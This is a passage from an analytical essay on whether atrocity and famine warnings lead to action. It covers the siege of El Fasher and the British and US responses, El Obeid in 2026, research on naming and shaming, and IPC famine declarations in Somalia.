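Britain leads the drafting of Security Council resolutions on Sudan, a role known as "penholder". In June 2024 the Council adopted Resolution 2736, which demanded that the RSF halt its siege of El Fasher. The British atrocity prevention team had pushed for the resolution. Kate Ferguson, who co-directs the British organisation Protection Approaches and has spent years lobbying the Foreign Office on Sudan, told the House of Commons International Development Committee that the resolution would not have happened without the team.

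The pause that followed is the best evidence in this case that a response to the warnings saved lives. Raymond told MPs that, according to a confidential source, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ordered the RSF's leaders to halt their assault when the resolution passed. He calls the UAE the RSF's main military backer. The lab's satellite images showed RSF vehicles stopping at the same time. Tens of thousands of people, and perhaps more than 100,000, left the city. Raymond said the UAE and the RSF then decided that nobody would enforce the resolution, and the attack resumed.

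The satellite images can show that the vehicles stopped, but the explanation for why they stopped depends on one anonymous source. June is also roughly when the rains return to Darfur, and the lab had predicted in 2023 that rain would hold the RSF back. Rain might explain why a pause that began for diplomatic reasons lasted long enough for so many people to leave, but it wouldn't explain a sudden halt on the day of a vote, if the timing was as exact as Raymond remembers. Emirati officials strongly deny the accusations about their role in the war, according to Common Dreams.

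The Council did not follow up with anything stronger. In November 2024 Britain and Sierra Leone proposed a resolution on protecting civilians in Sudan. Russia vetoed it, although every other member voted in favour, according to the British government's account in *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026) from the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid spending.

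### What Britain did with the warnings

Much of the published detail about how governments handled the warnings concerns Britain, because MPs asked about its response. Britain probably did more than most members of the Council, so the extra detail isn't a sign that it behaved worse than other countries.

On 15 May 2024 Raymond showed Foreign Office officials that the lab had used commercial data to track RSF members' phones. One phone had recently been at RSF headquarters sites in Darfur. It then travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours, at a time when no commercial flight ran between the two cities. Phones that reached Abu Dhabi went on to the premises of shell companies that, he says, the RSF's operations chief controlled. The officials asked him to publish this. They told him that the UAE was threatening the British government over any attempt to confront it, and that evidence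 from a university would give ministers political cover. The lab kept the phone data secret because it needed the data to predict attacks, and instead published evidence on weapons linked to the UAE.

A week later the prime minister called a general election. Andrew Mitchell, then a Foreign Office minister, had asked Ferguson and a colleague for a list of people he should phone about Sudan and what he might say to them. They were sending him the list when they heard about the election. Ferguson says the limits on what British ministers may do during a campaign stopped several things Mitchell had already started. She also thinks the incoming government had no plan ready for Sudan.

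That autumn, officials considered a paper on ways of protecting Sudanese civilians. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan* (2025) made the paper public eleven days before El Fasher fell. Ferguson, quoting the review, told MPs that the government had taken the least ambitious option. She blames a Foreign Office culture in which hesitating carries no penalty, and a reluctance in parts of the Sudan team to treat atrocity prevention as distinct from ordinary conflict work. She doesn't think money was the reason.

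In its reply, *Independent Commission for Aid Impact's review of UK aid to Sudan* (2025), the UK government accepted all seven of the review's recommendations but rejected the claim that it took the least ambitious approach to preventing atrocities. It pointed out that it had led efforts to set up a UN fact-finding mission on Sudan, twice secured an extension of the mission's mandate, supported the deployment of a specialist investigator of sexual violence, and spent £1.5 million on documenting attacks on civilians. These measures are worthwhile and might deter a future commander who fears a trial, but they mostly record atrocities and don't protect a city under siege. The government also conceded that its protection work could go further and said that it was designing two new programmes.

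Jenny Chapman, the minister for development and Africa, told MPs that she couldn't remember ministers rejecting the most ambitious option in any decision on Sudan, and promised to check. She had taken on the Africa brief only in September 2025, about a year after the options paper, so her memory doesn't establish what happened in 2024.

Early in 2025 Lammy visited Sudanese refugees in Chad. His aides phoned Raymond from there to ask for contact numbers in Washington, and he used the call to warn them about Zamzam, a camp of at least half a million people near El Fasher. He said months of hunger had left the residents so weak that many would die on the road if they had to flee. Within about ten days the RSF burned part of the camp. In April it overran the rest while Lammy was hosting an international conference on Sudan in London. Raymond says people died of exposure on the road, as he had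 warned. He knows of no British statement about the attack on the camp.

The last private warning he describes came on 26 September 2025, a month before the city fell. Lab staff told a British diplomat at the UN that the RSF had vehicles in position to cross the final minefield. The diplomat despaired of getting any options from London, so the lab drafted a cable for the diplomat to send, urging the government to plan immediately for a genocidal massacre. Raymond believes the diplomat sent it, but he doesn't know.

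Foreign Office officials had told the lab in 2024 to warn only once that El Fasher was falling, and only when it was sure. This was a bad instruction, because by the time anyone can be sure that a city is falling, little can be done to save its people, and a forecaster who may warn only once can't report that a danger has grown from possible to likely. But officials did have to decide which of many urgent messages to take to a minister, and the lab had called an assault imminent before. Officials would have done better to ask for a probability with each warning, so that they could later check how good the lab's judgment was.

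### Two explanations for the British response

Raymond thinks that ministers of both parties put Britain's relationship with the UAE ahead of the people of El Fasher. He doesn't blame the officials he dealt with, some of whom he calls heroic. Asked which explanation was right, Ferguson said both were, although she had seen bureaucratic caution more often.

Chapman doubted it was that simple. About twelve countries are interfering in Sudan, she said, and more than one supplies the RSF with drones. A government that publicly accuses one of them may lose whatever influence it has there, and Britain needs that influence to bring the warring parties and their backers to talks.

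This is a reasonable argument for trying private pressure first, but it gets weaker as the months pass without results. By October 2025 Britain had preserved its influence with the UAE for more than two years, and nobody has identified any benefit to El Fasher. Private diplomacy could have delayed the attack without leaving any public sign, but the main delay anyone has described followed a public resolution. Chapman's account is also hard to reconcile with the request that officials made in May 2024, if Raymond reports it correctly. The officials seem to have wanted the evidence released, but not by the British government.

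Five American officials cited by The Nation (2025) gave a similar account. They said President Biden and his senior team, particularly the adviser Brett McGurk, blocked serious action against the UAE. McGurk was working on closer relations between the UAE and Israel, and internal memos that involved the Gulf needed his clearance. The State Department had to mediate between the two armies without any pressure on the UAE, the RSF's backer. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the US government formally declared that the RSF was committing genocide in Darfur. Officials had reportedly hesitated because they thought a declaration would draw attention to Biden's denial that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. The declaration changed stated policy, and El Fasher fell nine months later.

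### The units built to receive warnings

Both governments had offices whose purpose was to stop warnings of this kind from getting lost.

The United States was first, when President Obama created the Atrocities Prevention Board in 2012 to bring together senior officials from across the government. An early-warning task force later replaced it. The Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act, which became law in January 2019, requires training for diplomats and reports to Congress, but it does not oblige the president to respond to any particular warning. Raymond also told MPs about an ambassador for war crimes issues, manuals for military and civilian planners, and a procedure that lets State Department staff send a formal atrocity alert to the National Security Council from outside the normal chain of command. He argued that "passion is no substitute for protocol" and recommended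 these to Britain as a model.

But the United States had all of these mechanisms during the siege of El Fasher, and it still did not put the pressure on the UAE that Raymond thought essential. The lab had warned through official US channels before it spoke to the British. A procedure can help get an alert past a timid middle manager, but if the obstacle is the president's own adviser, the alert only reaches someone who has already decided.

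Britain's version is the atrocity prevention team in the Foreign Office. The committee's chair, Sarah Champion, said it had about 25 people when she last met them, while Raymond spoke of a team of three or five. The Foreign Office employs 16,000 to 17,000 people worldwide. The team gives specialist advice to the officials who handle each country, and the government also uses Joint Analysis of Conflict and Stability (JACS) studies, which assess what drives violence in a given place. The Foreign Office trained 250 staff in atrocity prevention in the year to June 2026, though Chapman didn't know whether every ambassador gets this training.

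The team seems to have been good at its work but too junior to win arguments. Ferguson wants a written strategy and a "duty to consider" serious warnings for ministers, with some record of who decided to do nothing. The duty resembles the automatic trigger that the Genocide Prevention Task Force proposed for the United States in 2008. Chapman thought it could be good if officials used it sparingly. Had it existed in September 2025, Lammy's successor would have had to read the lab's cable and sign a record of her decision, though she could still have chosen to do nothing more.

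The team's future is uncertain. Westminster Brief's *Sudan humanitarian situation* records a parliamentary debate in December 2025 in which a speaker cited reports that the Foreign Office was reducing the team's work. Champion asked Will Hines, the department's humanitarian director, whether the number of atrocity specialists would rise or fall, and he replied that the old and new structures weren't comparable. His plan separates atrocity prevention from conflict prevention and puts early-warning analysis in another part of his directorate. The Sudan teams, however, have gained more than 15 staff, some of them advisers on atrocity prevention.

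### How many people died

The UN's human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the RSF takeover (Associated Press, *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack*, 2026). Raymond's testimony gives the same number but over six days. Sudan War Monitor's *No Exit from El Fasher*, a joint investigation with Al Jazeera and Lighthouse Reports, supports the UN's findings with survivor interviews, satellite images and videos.

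Raymond puts the toll far higher. He says the RSF may have murdered at least 60,000 people in October and November, which he calls a conservative estimate. He bases it on reports from people on the ground, UN figures, the work of Sudanese journalists, and more than 150 piles in satellite images that look like clusters of bodies. He leaves out deaths from hunger, disease and earlier attacks.

The two numbers don't strictly conflict. The UN's is a minimum for a few days, and investigators who must document each killing will always miss many. Raymond's covers a longer period and estimates how many people may have died. But a tenfold gap is too large to ignore. AFP's *Survivors tell of terrifying escape from Sudan's besieged El-Fasher* (2025) put the number of people trapped in the city that September at 260,000, so 60,000 deaths would mean that the RSF killed nearly one in four of them. That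 has happened in other genocides. But if every victim lay in one of the 150 piles, each pile would hold 400 bodies on average, so the estimate must rely heavily on the other sources, which are harder for outsiders to check.

Refugee counts suggest a high death toll but don't prove it. Monica Harding, one of the MPs at the June hearing, had heard at a border crossing in Chad that aid workers expected 90,000 people after the city fell and only 45,000 came. Some of the missing are presumably dead, but others may be in RSF detention or elsewhere in Darfur. It is safer to say that the RSF killed at least 6,000 people in the first days and probably many more afterwards. The figure of 60,000 is not a count, though MPs and journalists often repeat it as if it were. A full count may never be possible, because the RSF spent months burning and burying bodies.

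The character of the killing is less disputed. In a report issued in March (United Nations, 2026), the UN's fact-finding mission concluded that the RSF intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part. The lab had named the same two groups in July 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026), published a year after the takeover, quotes a resident who went back and found El Fasher destroyed and largely abandoned.

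### Which responses were feasible

People proposed several ways to protect El Fasher, and they differ a great deal in how realistic they were.

Raymond's proposal to send a brigade from South Sudan was the most direct option and probably the least likely to happen. It needed a new Security Council mandate, an agreement with the Sudanese government, which was fighting the war, and aircraft, field hospitals and a way to evacuate casualties, all within four months. Russia later vetoed a milder resolution, which suggests it would have blocked this one too. Raymond also suggested an exclusion zone patrolled from the air, which would have required some country to risk its pilots and perhaps fire on the RSF. No government is known to have offered. The Council can fairly be blamed for never drawing up a contingency plan, but a plan would not have produced the troops.

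Public statements were much easier. Britain could have announced at any time that it expected mass killing in El Fasher, without mentioning the UAE. Raymond thinks this alone would have been a powerful protection. That seems optimistic, because RSF fighters filmed their own killings and posted the videos online, apparently without fear of exposure. A statement might have worked better on the RSF's foreign backers, who have reputations to lose in London and Washington.

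Pressuring the UAE was the most promising option because Britain and the United States could have done it without a vote in the Council. They could have threatened to sanction particular companies or to restrict travel and arms sales. Amnesty International's *Sudan RSF atrocities in El Fasher* puts the value of British arms licences for the UAE at £377 million, and the British government could have suspended these itself. Raymond argues that the threat could have been modest, such as making it harder for powerful people to shop in Dubai.

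The June 2024 pause gives a rough idea of how many lives such pressure could save. Suppose it allowed 100,000 people to leave who would otherwise have been in El Fasher at the end. If 6,000 of the 260,000 people trapped there died, the risk of death was about 2.3%, so the pause saved around 2,300 lives. If 60,000 died, the risk was about 23% and the pause saved around 23,000. Both estimates of lives saved are probably too high, because many of those who fled in 2024 might have found another way out later. They also show the effect of pressure only if Raymond's source is right about why the RSF stopped. Still, even a small chance of saving thousands of people would have justified a serious attempt to repeat the pause in 2025.

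Confronting the UAE could also have failed. Chapman feared that a country selling drones to the RSF would cut its links with Britain. The UAE might have done that and kept sending weapons, or other suppliers might have replaced it. Raymond says that calling out the UAE would "absolutely" have saved lives, but also says in the same answer that nobody can guess what would have happened, which is more defensible.

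Some of the options from 2024 later proved workable. In a 2026 follow-up, ICAI found that Britain was pursuing more of them, including local protection work and an international coalition against atrocities in Sudan. Britain launched the coalition in February 2026, and it grew to seven members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Specter of Genocide Returns to Darfur* adds that the United States sanctioned three RSF commanders that month for their part in the siege and assault, after Britain and the EU had taken similar steps. The massacre had made Sudan a priority for ministers, and none of these measures required new technology or new laws.

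### El Obeid, 2026

After taking El Fasher, the RSF moved east into Kordofan, and the same people began to warn about El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, which is on the road between Darfur and Khartoum. About 500,000 people lived there before the war, and the arrival of displaced families has since doubled the population.

On 16 January 2026 the Yale lab reported that about a hundred new burial mounds had appeared in El Obeid in under two weeks and that the army was building earthen walls for a siege. Savage Minds' *Attacks Intensify in Kordofan* describes that report and repeated appeals by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, for governments to prevent another El Fasher. By late June RSF drones were hitting the city almost daily, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), and fuel, water and bread were running short. Raymond pointed out that El Obeid has one road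 in and one road out, so a panicked population would all flee by the same route during the cholera season.

Governments spoke up earlier over Al Obeid than they had over El Fasher. On 21 June, before any assault on the city itself, the headline of *Sudan's RSF closes in on strategic army-held Al Obeid* (Hendawi, 2026) reported that world powers were warning of fresh atrocities. Two days later Chapman told MPs that Britain had set out public consequences at the UN the week before and was talking privately to governments with influence. Hines said that reports from British diplomats had led to specific instructions for embassies and to talks with Egypt and the UAE, and that officials had prepared punitive measures in case the RSF attacked. He called this "clearly a better model" than the one used for El Fasher. Raymond welcomed the warnings but noted that Britain still hadn't publicly named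 the UAE.

The RSF had not taken El Obeid by late August. The most obvious reason is that the Sudanese army pushed the RSF westwards in late July and retook the main road to Khartoum, which eased the pressure on the city. Newsbeast's *Ο ηγέτης των Σουδανών παραστρατιωτικών απειλεί με ανεξέλεγκτη δράση των μαχητών του*, a Greek version of an AFP report, says that the RSF had spent months massing units around El Obeid for a large assault, and that the UN had been issuing warnings for weeks.

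Diplomacy may have helped to delay the assault until the army was ready. After the defeat, the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, announced that he would no longer rein in his fighters. This could mean that he had been holding them back, perhaps under foreign pressure, but a commander accused of genocide has good reasons to claim restraint, and the statement could also have been a threat. No published evidence shows that the RSF postponed an attack because of anything Britain or the UN did. El Obeid also had a military advantage over El Fasher, because its garrison could still get supplies from the east and a large friendly army was close enough to attack the besiegers.

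People around El Obeid are not safe. By late July, drones from both sides had killed more than a thousand people in Kordofan since the start of the year. Xinhua reported that an attack 15 kilometres from El Obeid killed at least 14 civilians on 14 August (*At least 14 killed in attack near El Obeid in central Sudan*, 2026). A volunteer lawyers' group blamed the RSF, which claimed to have captured the area, while a military source said the army had driven it off. The following week the RSF raided two villages southwest of the city. A local official said more than 1,000 people fled on foot to El Obeid (Chouiref, *RSF attacks kill 6, displace more than 1,000 in Sudan*, 2026).

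## Does public condemnation reduce killing? Studies across many atrocities

We can't tell from El Obeid whether public condemnation works, because the Sudanese army pushed the RSF back in the same summer. Social scientists try to get round this problem by comparing many countries over many years. Nearly all of their work concerns "naming and shaming", publicising abuses and the people responsible in order to press them to stop. These studies are the closest we have to large-sample evidence on the effect of public statements without force.

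Critics usually speak after the abuse has begun and want to influence the abuser, whereas an early-warning body tries to speak beforehand, to an outside government that might step in. Most research on shaming looks only at its effect on the target, as *How does shaming human rights violators abroad shape attitudes at home* points out. If shaming rarely works, that wouldn't prove warnings are useless, because a dictator may ignore criticism that would still persuade a foreign minister to open a border. Evidence that shaming works also wouldn't justify confidence in confidential notes, which perpetrators never read. The evidence is most relevant to public warnings that criticise somebody, such as the UN advisers' statements on incitement in Côte d'Ivoire.

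### Criticism and state terror

Hafner-Burton describes *Sticks and Stones* (2008) as the first global statistical analysis of the question. It covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted criticism from three sources: Amnesty International's press releases and reports, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Her broadest measure is how many of these sources criticised a country in a given year.

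She then looked at how governments behaved afterwards. One scale, from 0 to 8, measures "political terror", which includes killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Another, from 0 to 6, measures abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections. In effect, her regressions compare countries with similar populations, wealth, types of government, treaty commitments, involvement in war and recent records of abuse. They estimate whether those that drew more criticism one year behaved better or worse the next.

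| Outcome in the following year | Scale | Change per extra source of criticism | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political terror overall | 0–8 | +0.055 | No |
| Torture | 0–2 | +0.047 | Yes |
| Disappearances | 0–2 | +0.029 | Yes |
| Abuses of political rights | 0–6 | −0.019 | No |

Killing also rose slightly, but that result was borderline at best. When she counted only Amnesty's criticism, overall terror did rise by a statistically significant but tiny amount. Going from the lowest level of Amnesty criticism in her data to the highest raises the predicted terror score by about 0.1 points out of 8.

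The pattern is a little stronger over longer periods. Five years after the criticism, terror was about 0.2 points higher for each extra source, and political rights had improved slightly. After ten years, neither change was statistically significant.

Hafner-Burton concludes that governments often improve political rights after criticism but rarely reduce terror, and sometimes increase it. The lack of a reduction is the stronger evidence against shaming, because she tried many versions of the analysis and never found a clear fall in terror. The increases are too small, and too open to other explanations, to show that criticism does much harm.

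### Why criticised countries look worse

The obvious explanation is that critics, like early-warning bodies, concentrate on the worst cases. Controlling for each country's past terror removes part of this bias, but not the part that arises because critics can foresee future terror. The better they foresee it, the more harmful their criticism appears. Suppose Amnesty learns in December that a general is planning a purge, and it protests. If the purge follows in January, the protest will appear in the data to have provoked it.

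Critics don't choose cases by severity alone. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible terror score, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among Amnesty's ten most criticised, which also included Britain and the United States. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, a study of nearly 40,000 reports by more than 90 human rights organisations, found that groups that don't work directly with governments tend to write too much about states with good records and too little about states with bad ones. These groups have more information about countries with strong civil societies, where local people can collect it. This makes the direction of the overall bias hard to determine.

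Hafner-Burton tried to correct for selection with instrumental variables, which must affect how much criticism a country attracts but have no other connection to terror. For terror, she used the size of the armed forces and the share of UN General Assembly votes that a country missed. The size of the armed forces is a doubtful choice because a government with more soldiers also has more people to carry out repression. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.7, and she urges particular caution in reading it.

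Another problem is that researchers derive the terror scores from the US State Department's annual reports. Officials may investigate a country more thoroughly when it is in the news and record abuses they would otherwise have missed. Even a real increase in terror after criticism could be smaller than the increase that would have happened without it, as Hafner-Burton acknowledges.

### Criticism during a genocide

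Most of the governments in that study were not committing genocide. Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse!*, looked only at genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) already under way, and tested whether criticism made them less severe. He argued that perpetrators would cut back the killing to shift attention elsewhere, protect their reputation and relieve pressure from other states. He used ordered logit, a regression for outcomes in ranked categories, and found that the killing tended to be less severe after criticism from campaign groups, the media or international bodies.

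This is the most encouraging result in the literature, and it avoids the mistake of comparing genocides with peaceful countries. But it has its own selection problem, which could make criticism look more effective than it is. Outrage tends to be loudest when the killing is at its worst, and killing usually declines after a peak anyway, since the perpetrators may have won the war or driven out most of their intended victims. A study of killings already under way also can't show whether criticism would have prevented them.

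The results for genocide and for ordinary repression could both be right. *Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox*, a 2016 review by Conley-Zilkic, Brechenmacher and Sarkar for the World Peace Foundation, cautions that extreme violence may have different causes from the lower-level violence that some governments use routinely. A police force that tortures prisoners every year may get little attention from its own president and even less from foreign ones, whereas a genocide can threaten a government's trade, alliances and survival.

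They concluded that shaming can help reduce the scale of violence once mass atrocities have begun, but that diplomacy of any kind is unlikely to change a perpetrator's basic decision to use violence. They count frank public statements against targeting vulnerable groups among the more promising diplomatic measures before atrocities begin.

They also point out that most of the data come from media reports and human rights investigations, so researchers count only the violence that somebody sees. This can make shaming look more effective than it is, because a commander who responds to criticism by expelling journalists and burning the bodies will appear in the data to have killed fewer people.

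The effect of criticism also depends on who has to respond to it. *International Organizations and Government Killing* (DeMeritt 2012) treats killing by governments as a principal-agent problem, in which leaders who want people killed have to rely on others to do it. On this view, criticism could save lives without changing the leader's mind, for example by frightening officers who expect to face trial after a change of government. It might have less effect on a militia whose members want to kill.

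### The Holocaust museum's review of the evidence

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum has reviewed research on a dozen tools that outside governments use to prevent atrocities, including peacekeeping, mediation, sanctions and prosecutions. Its *Methodology Overview*, last updated in April 2024, describes keyword searches of five databases for work published between 1990 and 2020. The searches returned 43,394 results, of which 690 passed a check of titles and abstracts and 378 were included in the final review. Each included report had to present original research on real cases and reach a conclusion about a specific tool's effect on mass atrocities or something closely related, such as civil war. A second search, for 2021 and 2022, added 78 reports. Two people coded each report separately, then settled their disagreements.

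For naming and shaming, the first search returned 1,896 results, including 19 usable reports, and the second added three more. The museum's current page, *Naming and shaming*, lists 23 reports, one more than that total, and the newest is from 2022. Only two measure effects on mass atrocities, while the other 21 concern related outcomes such as civilian killings and human rights violations. The museum found mixed evidence on whether shaming works and limited evidence on what makes it work better.

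An earlier brief, *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes*, reported at least moderate support for one factor, finding that shaming is more effective when an intergovernmental organisation does it. That would favour the UN over a campaign group. But "moderate" is a low bar that two favourable studies could meet. The museum gives one point to a study finding that a factor helps against mass atrocities and half a point to a study of a related outcome. It subtracts points for contrary, mixed or null findings, and anything above one point counts as moderate.

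The museum admits that guidance on systematic reviews generally advises against counting votes like this. The method gives a weak study of a few cases the same weight as a careful study of a hundred countries. The museum defends it by arguing that the studies' methods and outcomes differ too much for anyone to combine their estimates properly, which seems right. But "mixed" then describes the spread of published conclusions, and is little help in judging whether the true effect is small, or large in some cases and harmful in others.

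The museum illustrates the tool with two cases. In September 2009, security forces in Guinea killed more than 150 people at a protest in a stadium. The United States publicly blamed the junta's leader, Moussa Dadis Camara, and France and the UN Secretary-General also condemned him. By the end of the year, Camara had left the country for medical treatment after an assassination attempt, and Guinea held elections in 2010. The EU, the African Union and the West African regional bloc had also imposed sanctions, and the International Criminal Court had begun looking into the massacre, so public condemnation probably deserves little of the credit for Camara's departure or the elections.

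In Darfur, years of condemnation came alongside sanctions, mediation, a criminal investigation and peacekeepers. The violence eventually fell but didn't stop, and President Omar al-Bashir stayed in power until 2019.

Fact-finding missions would be a closer match for early warning, because their main product is information. The museum hasn't completed its review of them, according to its *Fact-finding* page. Conley-Zilkic and colleagues list them as a legal tool but concentrate on prosecutions. So neither review shows whether sending investigators reduces killing, though governments often choose this response, as Britain did over Sudan.

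Research on shaming has also grown slowly. Most of the new studies in the museum's 2023 update of its review were about peacekeeping or mediation, according to *What does recent research say about the effectiveness of atrocity prevention*.

### Backlash and changes of tactics

Critics of shaming mainly worry that perpetrators may become more violent out of defiance or fear, or may reduce one kind of abuse but compensate by increasing another.

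Hafner-Burton describes how the first could happen. International publicity can encourage a government's opponents at home, and a leader who feels threatened may crush them before they can organise. Armed groups may also commit atrocities to attract attention, and the government may respond with its own.

An essay in Public Seminar argues that the reaction to criticism depends on who makes it. Criticism from an ally is more credible and more effective, but allies rarely offer it. Rivals criticise each other constantly, and this often provokes defiance. If that is right, the average effect in these studies comes mostly from criticism by rivals, so it understates what criticism by allies could do. Conley-Zilkic and colleagues likewise found that outsiders have more influence over perpetrators when the target state is an ally. British or American criticism of the UAE over El Fasher might therefore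 have had more effect than another UN statement.

Outside criticism may also need other pressure to work. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* used Reuters reports to record each time a human rights organisation criticised a government. Criticism alone didn't improve the government's behaviour, but it helped when local groups or other outside actors were also applying pressure.

Nigeria in the 1990s is Hafner-Burton's main example of a government changing tactics. General Sani Abacha seized power in 1993, jailed his critics and, in 1995, hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners. Amnesty, the Western press and the UN all condemned him. Abacha cared enough about his image to issue a book and a video defending himself. He also held local elections, which a foreign government might have taken as progress, but his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting.

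But terror continued under Olusegun Obasanjo, the elected president who took over in 1999, for a different reason. Obasanjo improved political rights and opened investigations into past abuses, but he couldn't disarm the groups involved in ethnic and local fighting, which killed almost 1,000 people within a few months. Hafner-Burton says her statistics can't distinguish a leader who swaps one abuse for another from a leader who can fix only some of them. A rise in terror alongside an election doesn't establish a swap, because terror might have been just as high without the concession.

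One of her results does look like substitution. Among criticized countries, those that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture were more likely to increase killing afterwards. Perhaps some governments killed prisoners they would otherwise have tortured and released. But she ran so many comparisons that a few striking results would appear by chance.

Snyder (2019) thinks the social science evidence for relying on shaming is tenuous at best. This fairly describes the average effects but is a weaker argument against condemning a genocide in progress. A statement takes very little effort, and Krain's results suggest it may save lives. The case for restraint is stronger where a leader faces an election or an uprising and could easily turn on his opponents.

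### Direct tests of warnings

Researchers could test warnings from several bodies in the same way. The UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination has an early-warning and urgent-action procedure, and the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, publishes regular alerts about countries at risk. No known study measures whether either kind of warning reduces deaths. The museum's 456 reports don't answer this question, because the museum did not include early warning among the tools it searched for.

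Such a study would be hard but possible. It could compare countries that narrowly qualified for an alert with countries that narrowly missed one, if the body recorded its assessments at the time. Researchers would need access to confidential notes like those of the UN's genocide adviser, even if only after some years.

The best statistical evidence on outside governments comes from *The impact of human rights ingo shaming on humanitarian interventions*, which covers all non-Western countries from 1990 to 2005. It found that military intervention on humanitarian grounds was more likely where human rights organisations had publicised abuses. The proposed explanation, that information about suffering changes opinion abroad and governments then act, is close to the theory behind early warning. The selection problem is severe here too, because the suffering that attracts campaigners could also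 lead governments to intervene without a campaign.

If the effect is real, public information can lead governments to act, but it is less certain whether their action saves anyone. Conley-Zilkic and colleagues found an extremely mixed record for military tools. Some of the studies they reviewed found that only armed confrontation with the perpetrators reduced the killing once it had reached the scale of genocide, while others found much better results for neutral UN peacekeepers.

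## Famine classification: Somalia, Sudan and Gaza

Famine warnings are easier to test than warnings of genocide. Analysts publish them, the definition of famine is numerical, and donors record what they give and when. Anyone can check whether donors gave money after a warning, although it's hard to tell how many people the money saved.

Most of these warnings use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a shared scale run by a partnership that includes UN agencies and aid organisations. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, follows the same rules but does its own analysis.

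### Five phases and three thresholds

The scale has five phases: little or no food insecurity (Phase 1), stress (Phase 2), crisis (Phase 3), emergency (Phase 4), and catastrophe or famine (Phase 5). Officials who speak of "acute hunger" usually mean Phase 3 or worse.

Phase 5 can describe either a household or an area. A household is in "catastrophe" when it has an extreme lack of food and faces starvation. "Famine" applies only to areas, and in its fact sheet the IPC (2025) sets three thresholds for it:

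1. At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
2. At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
3. At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease.

In a city of 500,000 people, the third threshold means 100 deaths a day, a rate that would kill about 7% of the population in a year. Thousands of people can therefore be starving in a place that is not officially in famine.

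Specialists from the partner organisations do the first analysis, usually in a working group for each country. According to UNICEF USA, they use household surveys and measurements of children's arms, or phone surveys and satellites where they can't travel. The working group can announce a "risk of famine" by itself, which means famine is plausible but not the most likely outcome. Anything stronger, including a projection that famine is the most likely outcome in the next three or four months, goes to the Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts. FEWS NET (2024) says that neither it nor other food security organisations will classify a famine without the committee's review.

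The committee sometimes rejects the analyses it reviews. In May 2024 it found a FEWS NET analysis of northern Gaza implausible because the evidence was weak and conflicting (World Peace Foundation, 2024). It concluded that it couldn't tell whether there was a famine.

A famine finding doesn't oblige anyone to act. Donors don't have to pay, and armies don't have to open a road. The laws of war forbid using starvation of civilians as a weapon, whether or not the IPC has classified a famine.

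### Somalia in 2011

On 20 July 2011 the UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, and added four more areas over the next two months. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) puts the death toll at 258,000. Tens of thousands of those deaths occurred before the declaration.

Analysts had warned for 11 months. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counted 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors from August 2010 onwards. These included a specific famine warning in March 2011, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). But donations stayed flat, below the level of recent years. By 20 July, donors had given $309 million towards the UN's 2011 appeal. A month later the total was $625 million, which means they gave more in that month than in the previous seven.

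Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and early-warning systems, and he thinks their incentives explain the delay. Releasing money for a crisis that never comes may end an official's career, because the waste is easy to trace, whereas nobody in particular is to blame if the money arrives late. Aid agencies didn't increase their appeal before the declaration because they thought it politically unrealistic to ask for more.

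Aid was also hard to deliver because al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, controlled the areas where people were starving. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, had left southern Somalia in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Aid workers feared prosecution under US counter-terrorism law if any food reached al-Shabaab, and donors had halved their funding for the area since 2008. Seal and Bailey argue that Western governments cared more about weakening al-Shabaab than about preventing a famine. Some organisations, such as the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières, still had access, so donors had some way to help.

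The legal problem also makes the effect of the declaration hard to judge. After months of negotiation, the US government agreed on a licence that let aid groups work in al-Shabaab's territory at about the same time as the UN declared famine. Some of the money that arrived in August may have been held back until the licence was agreed.

### Somalia in 2017 and 2022

Somalia had severe droughts again in 2017 and 2022, and both times funding arrived before any famine declaration. *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (Daniel Maxwell, Matthew Day and Peter Hailey, Feinstein International Center, 2023) compares funding before and after each finding. The table's death estimates come from *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which took the first one from an earlier UN-commissioned study.

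| Finding | Funding in the 4 months before | Funding in the 4 months from the finding | Estimated excess deaths in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011: famine | $94m | $1,028m | 256,000 (2010–12) |
| January 2017: famine projected | $202m | $570m | 79,600 (2017–19) |
| April 2022: risk of famine | $366m | $1,107m | 71,100 (January 2022 to June 2024) |
| August 2022: famine projected | $1,107m | $431m | Same crisis as April 2022 |

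Funding fell after the August 2022 projection because the big increase had already come, mostly from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). USAID had based its decision on private messages from FEWS NET going back to late 2021, rather than on a public warning. This is an unusually clear case of a warning leading to a donor's decision.

The response in 2017 looked much worse at first. That March the Financial Times reported that the UN had received only $100.6 million of the $865.3 million it had requested three weeks earlier. Kevin Watkins, head of Save the Children UK, complained to the paper about the lack of detailed planning. By September he was praising donors, writing in *How to Free Children Like Samira from Somalia's Cycle of Drought* (Watkins 2017) that they had delivered $667 million so far that year and that the famine "didn't happen".

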